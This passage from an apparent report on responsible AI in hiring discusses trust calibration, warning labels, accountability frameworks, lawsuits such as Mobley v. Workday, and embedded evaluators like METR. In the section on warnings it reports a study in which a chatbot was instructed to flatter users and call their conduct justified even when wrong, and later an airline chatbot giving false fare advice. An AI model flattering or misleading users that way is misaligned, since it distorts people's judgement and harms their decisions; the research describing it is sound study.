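The label led the recruiter to accept eight more good recommendations, but also ten more bad ones. An employer that tracked only how often recruiters followed the tool would see a rise from 76% to 94% and might call the label a success.

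A formula shows when a label like this helps. If *a* is the share of right recommendations that the recruiter follows and *b* is the share of wrong ones, then:

right decisions = 80*a* + 20(1 − *b*)

Before the label was added, people followed 85% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they followed 95% and 90%. There are four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the label improves decisions only if the share of wrong recommendations followed rises by less than four times as much as the share of right ones. It rose by five times as much, so the label made decisions worse.

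Good calibration also requires a recruiter to know which recommendations to doubt, not just to follow the tool as often as it is right. If the tool were right on 80 of 100 recommendations, a recruiter who followed 80 at random would, on average, accept 64 of the right ones and reject 4 of the wrong ones, making only 68 right decisions.

Someone who followed every recommendation without reading any applications would make 80 right decisions, as many as the recruiter made before the label. The recruiter's judgement added nothing on balance at that stage, because it rejected as many good recommendations as bad ones. After the label, it led to slightly fewer right decisions than following every recommendation would have.

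These sums give every mistake the same weight, which the parties would not do. The employer loses an hour if the tool wrongly recommends an interview. If it wrongly recommends a rejection, an applicant loses a chance at the job, and the employer will probably never find out.

Calibration is hard to measure in real hiring because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. An employer could run a trial with old applications that experienced recruiters had already assessed without the tool. It would show the label to half of the recruiters in the trial and count how many of the tool's right and wrong recommendations each group followed. The earlier assessments would contain errors, but the trial would reveal far more than a questionnaire about trust.

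The numbers in the example are invented, but there is some evidence that trust makes people less watchful. Gillespie and colleagues modelled how often employees engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering a tool's limitations. Employees who trusted AI more did this less, with a coefficient of −0.24 after controlling for AI literacy and several other factors. This is a correlation in survey answers, so it cannot prove that trust made employees less watchful. People who dislike checking may be quicker to say they trust AI.

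### Warnings

If reassurance can cause overtrust, a warning might prevent it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

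The 2,610 participants each described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. At random, participants saw one of four versions of the screen:

- no label
- a banner stating that the chatbot is AI, not human
- a banner adding that it may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong
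- the same warning with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and answered questions about repairing the relationship, for example by apologising.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any of these measures, but the explicit warnings made people think less of the chatbot. Average trust in its moral qualities was 0.18 standard deviations lower with the shorter warning and 0.16 lower with the longer one. A difference of 0.2 on this scale, known as *d*, is conventionally small. Trust in the chatbot's performance was 0.11 lower with either warning, and people were slightly less likely to want to use it again. Neither warning reliably changed how far people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

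The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the longer warning, trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a small benefit remains possible. The evidence is firmer for people's intention to make amends, which changed by −0.01 with the longer warning. The interval excludes an improvement of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for.

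Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads users in general while doubting that it is misleading them. A hiring tool doesn't flatter recruiters, so the explanation may not apply to it. But a banner saying the scores may be wrong could similarly make recruiters think less of the tool without changing their shortlists. The employer might then believe it had dealt with the problem.

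Because every participant talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, the experiment also cannot show whether a warning helps people tell bad advice from good. The warnings might have lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can create overconfidence, because users take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. In this exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings on short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer appeared in small print at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them.

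The claim about overconfidence rests on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This can happen, but the study does not show how often, and it did not test whether anyone made a worse decision. Its main measure, participants' ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them, is also doubtful. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold. People evidently cannot report very well what has influenced them, so it would be better to observe their decisions.

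### Certificates and proofs

People often say that certificates would reassure them. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if measures such as human oversight, monitoring for reliability or independent checks were in place. In theory a certificate should help, because the vendor knows much more about the tool than the buyer does, and a credible outside body can narrow that gap in knowledge.

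Experiments on whether labels increase trust have given mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes one team that found labels had no effect on trust in online shopping and then, years later, found them highly effective. For AI, one study reported that labels increased trust and another found no increase. This may be because labels matter only while people are undecided, and add little once a system seems trustworthy enough.

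Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on the energy ratings for household appliances. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, but their trust in a label depended on who had issued it. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviews can help someone design a label, but they do not show that labels lead to better decisions.

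A stronger form of assurance is formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a certain property for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, use the example of a program that invests people's money. A proof could guarantee that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every client who wants to avoid risk. In logical notation:

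∀*x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

Here *x* is any client's input and *f*(*x*) is the portfolio the program recommends. The proof covers only this property, so the portfolio may still lose money. A vendor could similarly prove that changing an applicant's name never changes the hiring tool's score, without showing that the score predicts who will do the job well.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. One group had a robo-advisor with no information about quality checks. A second group's robo-advisor had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, and a third group's had a formal proof. The last group had a certified human adviser. The researchers also told participants the limits of each assurance, for instance that the certificate did not ensure that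 the robo-advisor worked correctly.

Neither form of assurance increased trust. On a five-point scale, the robo-advisor scored 3.16 without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences small enough to be chance. The average investment rose from about €51,700 without assurance to €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but this was not significant either. The median was €50,000 in the first two groups and €65,000 with the proof. The researchers find this suggestive, and it may be, but amounts varied so widely within each group that a larger study would have to confirm it. Participants were also investing imaginary money, so their choices are closer to stated intentions than to actual behaviour.

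People's confidence that they knew how the robo-advisor worked rose from 2.95 out of 5 without assurance to 3.30 when they read that a proof existed, a significant difference. Reading this did not teach them how the program chooses investments. Their added confidence could be harmful, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a false sense of understanding made people rely more on AI advice.

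At the end of the experiment, half of the participants read that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Tausch and colleagues had told them that the market was partly responsible for the result, so a single outcome was weak evidence of the adviser's quality. It still changed their trust substantially, whereas a proof hardly affected it. A recruiter might similarly give up on a good hiring tool after one disastrous interview, or trust a poor one because it found last year's best recruit.

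People can also misunderstand what a seal covers. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early years of online shopping in which consumers took a seal vouching for a website's business practices and security as a promise about the quality of the products. A recruiter could likewise mistake the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a judgement on the scores.

### Admitting to AI use

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI for their work than in people who did not mention it. The researchers attribute this to a sense that using AI makes the work less legitimate. Staying silent is also risky, because trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

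The experiments concerned trust in the person who used AI, not in the AI system. They show that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less, which gives employees a motive to hide it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of employees who used AI admitted to having hidden it or presented its output as their own work. The experiments do not show that the lower trust was a mistake. An applicant who trusts an employer less after learning that software scored their form may be judging correctly.

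This makes trust scores a poor target for a responsible-AI programme. An employer that tells applicants about its hiring tool may score lower on a trust survey than one that keeps quiet, even though it has given applicants information they need to question a decision. A manager whose bonus depended on the survey would have a reason to stop telling them.

### What might improve calibration

In these experiments, explicit warnings and the disclosure of AI use lowered trust, while certificates and proofs did not reliably change attitudes. No measure was shown to improve calibration, but the experiments could hardly have detected an improvement. Detecting one requires giving people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting which ones they follow, whereas these studies used a chatbot that always sided with the user, a single investment, or ratings of short texts.

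Peters and Visser think part of the trouble is that researchers treat distrust as the mere absence of trust. Lowering someone's general willingness to rely on a tool makes them reject good recommendations along with bad ones. To avoid overtrust, people need to recognise specific reasons not to rely on a tool, which they call a healthy amount of distrust. A recruiter can think highly of a hiring tool and still know that it misreads foreign qualifications.

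This favours specific information over general labels. Peters and Visser list proposals from research on human-robot teams, such as showing users examples of the system's failures, its past performance and its known limits, or alerting them when an error is likely. A recruiter who saw the message "this score is often too low for applicants who trained abroad" would know which applications to reread, but a banner reading "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help them choose because it applies equally to all 300 applications.

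Explaining individual outputs is another possible way to build trust. The studies that Peters and Visser review found that explanations can increase trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged, although many developers assume they increase it. Peters and Visser point out that a decrease can be a success. If the tool's explanation shows that it marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in employment, and the gap was parental leave, the recruiter has a good reason to overrule it. A vendor that judged its explanations by whether they raised users' trust would count this one as a failure.

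The evidence on training is also inconsistent. Tausch and colleagues believe that explanations and training have helped people calibrate their trust but have left users responsible for judging the system correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53%, against 40% without it), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Differences in how often employees used AI did not fully explain the second result. Training may teach people to check AI output while also making them comfortable enough to skip the check.

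### When people should trust more

People sometimes trust a good system too little, and raising trust is then the right thing to do. In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, participants gave a human adviser 0.27 standard deviations more money than they gave the robo-advisors. If the robo-advisors were equally good and cheaper, this preference would cost people money. But the scenario did not establish which adviser was better, so the preference may have been reasonable.

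The case for raising trust is strongest when a system is very accurate. Suppose the hiring tool's recommendations were right 95 times out of 100 instead of 80, and the reassuring label affected the recruiter as before. The recruiter would again follow 95% of the right recommendations instead of 85%, and 90% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Right decisions would rise from about 84 to about 91. The recruiter would still catch a smaller share of the tool's mistakes, but the tool would make only five. Following every recommendation would raise the number of right decisions further, to 95.

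Before relying on this argument, an employer needs an accuracy figure from tests on its own vacancies and evidence that recruiters are mostly wrong when they disagree with the tool. A recruiter who keeps overruling it may know, for instance, that the job has changed since the vendor last updated the model. If the tool passes both checks, showing recruiters the results for their own vacancies would be a better way to raise trust than a seal, because those results can also show where the tool does badly.

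Greater trust in a tool that is accurate on average can still harm some groups. Suppose the same tool is right only 60 times out of 100 for applicants who trained abroad. If the label has the same effect as before, the recruiter's correct decisions about these applicants would fall from 75 in 100 to 61. The employer's overall results would still improve if the group were small enough.

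## Accountability: who answers to whom, and with what consequences

A recruiter who knows exactly how far to trust a hiring tool will still sometimes make a mistake by following it. An applicant who loses an interview that way needs somebody who has to explain the decision and who will face consequences if the explanation is poor. Responsible-AI programmes call this accountability and promise it, but their founding documents seldom define the word.

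### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, tried to give the word a meaning that researchers could check against facts. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing in 2007 about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" without a shared idea of what was missing. The definition describes a relationship between two parties, and has these parts:

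- actor: the person or organisation that has to answer for its conduct
- forum: whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist
- account: the actor's explanation and justification of what it did, which it has an obligation to give
- questioning: the forum can ask for more and challenge what it hears
- judgement: the forum can approve or condemn the conduct
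- consequences: something may happen to the actor as a result

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because they separate being held to account from volunteering information. Bad publicity can count as a consequence. When the former European commissioner Edith Cresson faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, the case went to court, but the publicity also did great damage to her career. The forum can also leave the consequences to others, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

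Bovens also separates accountability from consultation, because an actor gives an account after it has acted. An employer that asks applicants for their views before buying a hiring tool may choose a better one, but it has not yet answered to them for anything.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) traced much of the confusion about accountability to two uses of the word. Some people use it for a virtue, roughly a willingness to act openly and fairly, and others for a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The first use is popular with politicians. Melvin Dubnick counted between 50 and 70 bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, and in most of them the word hardly appeared again.

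An employer can have accountability as a virtue without having it as a mechanism. A conscientious head of recruitment may look into every complaint even though nobody can force them to, but applicants may lose that benefit when someone else takes the job. The virtue is also much harder to establish than the mechanism, because standards of good conduct vary with the role and the setting. An outsider can check for the mechanism by asking who the forum is, what it may ask, and what it or anyone else can do about a bad answer.

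### Openness, explanations and named owners

Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability, though people often treat the two as synonyms. A forum needs information, but publishing it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. Suppose the vendor publishes its tool's error rates for every group of applicants. A regulator could use the figures in an investigation, or a journalist could use them in a story, but if neither looks at them, the vendor does not have to answer any questions.

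Explaining individual decisions is also not enough for accountability. An employer might tell an applicant that its hiring tool marked them down for a two-year gap in employment. This explains the score but doesn't justify it, because the applicant still doesn't know why the employer thinks a gap is a good reason to reject someone. Accountability requires that the applicant can ask for that reason and get someone to reconsider the decision.

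A programme may also appoint an owner for each system, as the employer did when it gave the head of recruitment the authority to stop the tool. Everyone then knows who should answer for the system, but someone else still has to ask the questions, and the owner may be unable to answer them. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers and keeps no record of which version scored which application, the owner cannot reconstruct how a bad decision was made. If the employer has no other way to sort 300 applications, the owner will hesitate to switch the tool off.

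An employer could test a hiring tool's owner with a rehearsal. It would time how long the owner takes to halt the tool, then ask for an explanation of a rejection from six months ago. Failing would be embarrassing, but far less so than being unable to account for the tool in court.

### Four barriers from 1996

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as computers took over important work, and described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines these barriers for machine learning. It begins with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. The barriers make it hard to see who meets these conditions, or let people escape blame even when they clearly do.

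#### Many hands

Large software projects involve so many people that nobody is responsible for every decision. In machine learning, one group may choose the data and decide what the model should predict, another may train many versions and select the best by some measure, and a third may monitor the selected model in use. Developers also build on general-purpose models made by many people at larger companies.

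Suppose the hiring tool underrates applicants who trained abroad. The fault might lie in a language model the vendor licensed, the past hiring decisions the vendor trained its tool on, or the cut-off score the employer chose. Each firm can truthfully say that the others contributed. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but technically possible to trace such a harm to its source, so an inquiry should not end just because the causes are complicated.

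The barrier also makes it unclear to whom the vendor owes an explanation. The tool raises the risk of wrongful rejection for everyone who trained abroad, but only some of them lose an interview because of it. The explanation might be owed to only those applicants or to the whole group.

#### Bugs

Programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, as if no one were responsible for them. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because even a good model makes errors. Experts distrust a model that scores 100%, since it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases.

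Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed cancer as expected. If it performs worse, they can blame a bug instead of admitting negligence.

A little arithmetic can test the excuse. In 500 cases, a system with 94% accuracy should make about 30 errors. If the errors are independent of one another, their standard deviation is:

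√(500 × 0.94 × 0.06) ≈ 5.3

If the system makes 35 errors when 30 were expected, that could easily be bad luck, while 60 would mean that it is much less accurate than its developers said. Even if it makes exactly 30, somebody decided that six errors in every hundred were acceptable. That person can explain why, and a forum can ask whether they considered who would suffer from the errors.

#### The computer as scapegoat

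People can also avoid blame by blaming the computer, and Freiman saw this danger in calling AI systems trustworthy. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, and Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for the same reason. NIST's description of trustworthy systems as "accountable and transparent" encourages the same mistake.

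Air Canada came close to making this argument before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline in November 2022, after his grandmother died, and relied on its chatbot for information about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal found Air Canada owed users of the chatbot a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

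Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the airline had to explain itself to a tribunal that could question it, judge it and make it pay. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, so it is a weak precedent. The case was also unusually easy because one company ran the whole website and the loss was the difference between two fares. An applicant to the employer with the hiring tool faces two companies, has probably never seen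 the score, and cannot prove that they would have got the job.

#### Ownership without liability

Software companies own and profit from their products but refuse responsibility for the harm those products cause, often through terms of service that customers accept with a click. As a result, an injured person may have no claim against a vendor even when everyone agrees that the vendor was at fault.

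The licence for a hiring tool might cap the vendor's liability to the employer at one year's fees. The employer could have negotiated better terms, but the job applicant took no part in the negotiation. Whether the applicant can hold the vendor liable depends on how courts interpret laws written before such tools existed.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a failure in an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

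One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed a system that handed over control at such a difficult moment, and those who decided how much practice pilots needed.

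The recruiter is in a similar position. The employer may assure applicants that a human makes every final decision, but if the recruiter has one afternoon for 300 applications, that assurance mainly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong. A forum should therefore ask whether the recruiter had the time and information to disagree with the tool, and whether managers discouraged them from doing so. Managers who discouraged disagreement should answer for the result.

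A recruiter who knew that the tool misreads foreign qualifications and had time to check, but followed its score anyway, still deserves some of the blame.

### A vendor in court

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in California in 2023, is the most important test of whether vendors must answer to applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and allegedly received a rejection within the hour.

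Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the federal claims proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday acted as an employment agency, but pointed out that the statutes count an employer's agents as employers (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). If employers hand over a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, the company that performs it may be their agent, whether it uses software or people.

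At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be.

This is a strong argument for letting applicants sue vendors, but it doesn't show that Workday discriminated against anyone, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

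Lin has since allowed the case to expand. In May 2025 she provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim, a step with a low legal bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' later additions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In one of these additions, the plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history.

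That claim should worry the compliance officer who found no law protecting the long-term unemployed. Some of them were out of work because they were ill, so a tool that penalises gaps in employment may be penalising a disability.

Workday says that the allegations are false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and that it rigorously tests its products "as part of our Responsible AI program". The company can tell the press this without showing the tests, but in court the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask to see them, and a judge or jury can decide how much they prove.

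The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them. Workday asked Lin not to let applicants bring their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination as a class, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Several of its arguments are versions of the many-hands problem:

- two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data
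- each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them
- recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject
- for most of the 15,000, no evidence shows that the features scored them at all

Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. One would expect a difference if the features did harm, but these descriptions may not reveal it, because most job applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. A more useful test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants, which the descriptions do not provide. The company also points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. This weakens the plaintiffs' case, but the same data cannot show that the tools treat older people fairly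 either.

These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few are likely to do so over jobs they might not have got anyway. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

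### What the applicant can demand

A recruiter normally answers to the employer, so an applicant can ask the recruiter for reasons but can rarely insist on getting them. The employer made the decision, so it is the natural party to answer for it. The vendor answers to the employer under their contract, and may also have to answer to applicants if courts follow Lin's reasoning.

| Actor | What the applicant can ask for | Who can insist on an answer | Possible consequences |
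|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | A reason for the rejection and a second reading | The recruiter's manager | A corrected decision; discipline for carelessness |
| Employer | Whether it used AI, the main factors, and a review by a person with authority to change the outcome | A court or regulator, where the law gives applicants a claim | A new decision, damages or an order to change the process |
| Vendor | Test results, and a record of how the tool scored the application | The employer, if the contract allows it; a court, if the vendor counts as the employer's agent | Loss of the contract; damages |

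The law determines how many of these requests are enforceable. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. An employer may reply that its recruiter was involved, in which case the right depends on how much the recruiter actually did. In Connecticut, according to Mills, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Applicants still have to prove discrimination under such a rule.

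Applicants also need to know that an employer is using AI, or the rest of the table is of little use to them. Claims Journal reports that lawsuits over hiring tools remain rare, and that experts think this may be because many applicants don't know when employers use AI and because such cases are complex.

Without waiting for a court, an employer could appoint someone outside the recruitment department to hear complaints, with the power to reopen a decision while the job is still vacant. Its contract could require the vendor to supply the relevant records within a few days. The applicant would then have one place to complain, and the employer and vendor could resolve between themselves who was at fault.

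### Boards, regulators and resident evaluators

Some forums oversee an organisation's conduct as a whole instead of hearing individual complaints. They differ in what they can see, what they can publish and what they can do to the organisation.

| Forum | Access | Power to publish | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Almost anything it thinks to ask for | Can publish, but seldom does | Can stop projects and dismiss executives |
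| Internal ethics committee | What managers show it | Depends on its terms; members can resign publicly | Usually none |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Can evaluate the models | Has to protect trade secrets | Can fine developers and restrict access to the EU market |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Similar to an employee's for METR at Anthropic; an agreed scope at OpenAI | Can publish, subject to redactions | None |

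#### Inside the company

A board has more power over a company than any outsider, but its members are responsible for the company's success and may not want to hear that a profitable product harms people who are not customers. The employer's board might never discuss the hiring tool unless it became a legal or financial problem.

Ethics committees may care more about such people, but they usually only advise. In 2022 Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, although most of its AI ethics board had voted against even a limited trial with police. Nine members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project. The resignations were an informal consequence of the kind Bovens had in mind, but committee members can use this sanction only once.

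#### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission formal powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many other products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is:

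the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The percentage determines the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers offer little to a rejected applicant. Even if the vendor built its recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, an investigation of that model would not reveal where the employer set its cut-off score. The Act places recruitment tools in a separate category of high-risk systems, with duties that include documentation and human oversight. An amendment has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

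#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to examine this withheld information on the public's behalf.

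Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

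METR's first months at Anthropic show how much redactions matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

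That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, and it also protects the company's commercial secrets. Readers cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves, but they know that something is missing, because METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

Evaluators can still criticise a company that gives them access. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research, but found the report's evidence insufficient on its own. METR also expected Anthropic to update the public version.

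Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

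According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves the social ties. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which predates the arrangement with Anthropic, says METR did not mean to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight or accountability.

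Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but not the same authority. A bank examiner from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) works for a government agency that can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

Gyges is right about that difference, but a forum without authority of its own can still hold someone to account. Bovens accepts obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits, and counts ombudsmen as forums even when they cannot punish anyone. Anthropic would also damage its reputation if it ended METR's access after a critical report. But audit offices and many ombudsmen depend on parliaments to act on their findings, and METR has no such body to act on its own. Its reports would have more influence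 if a regulator such as the European Commission could see the redacted evidence and had to respond to it.

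## Mitigating risk: from a principle to a tested control

A court or regulator assessing whether a hiring tool is fair will want to know how the employer defined fairness, how it tested the tool and what it did about the result. An employer that has only a principle cannot answer these questions. To mitigate a risk, a programme has to turn the principle into a series of decisions that somebody makes and writes down.

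### From principle to decisions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the US risk management framework, divides this work among four functions:

- govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and decide how much risk the organisation will tolerate
- map: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could harm them
- measure: test the system before release and regularly afterwards
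- manage: decide what to do about the risks, including whether to use the system at all

NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, though it expects most organisations to start with map once governance is in place. The employer with the hiring tool might apply them to its fairness principle as follows:

| Step | NIST function | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
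| Name the harm | Map | The tool's owner, after asking recruiters and applicants | Who could lose what, and how |
| Choose a measure | Measure | The owner, with an analyst and a lawyer | The measure, and why the employer rejected the others |
| Set a threshold | Govern | Senior management | A dated pass mark |
| Test | Measure | An analyst who had no part in buying the tool | Data, tool version and results for each group |
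| Apply a control | Manage | The owner, with the vendor | What changed, and the results of a new test |
| Accept or refuse the remaining risk | Manage | A named executive | A signed decision with reasons |
| Monitor | Measure and manage | The owner, who can stop the tool | Logs, complaints and repeated results |

The people listed in the third column are only suggestions. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, and it wants people who did not develop the system to help assess it. Otherwise it lets organisations divide up the work and choose their own thresholds.

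### Choosing a measure and a threshold

An unfair hiring tool could do several kinds of harm. It might shortlist people from one group less often than people from another, or miss more of the good candidates in one group. Its recommendations might also be less dependable for one group, so that recruiters learn to doubt them. Each of these harms has its own measure:

- impact ratio: the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest rate
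- error rates: the share of qualified applicants whom the tool misses and the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, compared between groups
- precision: the share of selected applicants who are qualified, compared between groups

The impact ratio is the easiest to calculate because it doesn't require anyone to judge who was qualified. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a tool overlooked qualified candidates or there were fewer of them to find.

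The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from guidelines by the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under its "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer may still use the selection procedure if it can show that the procedure is valid, for example that its scores predict important parts of job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

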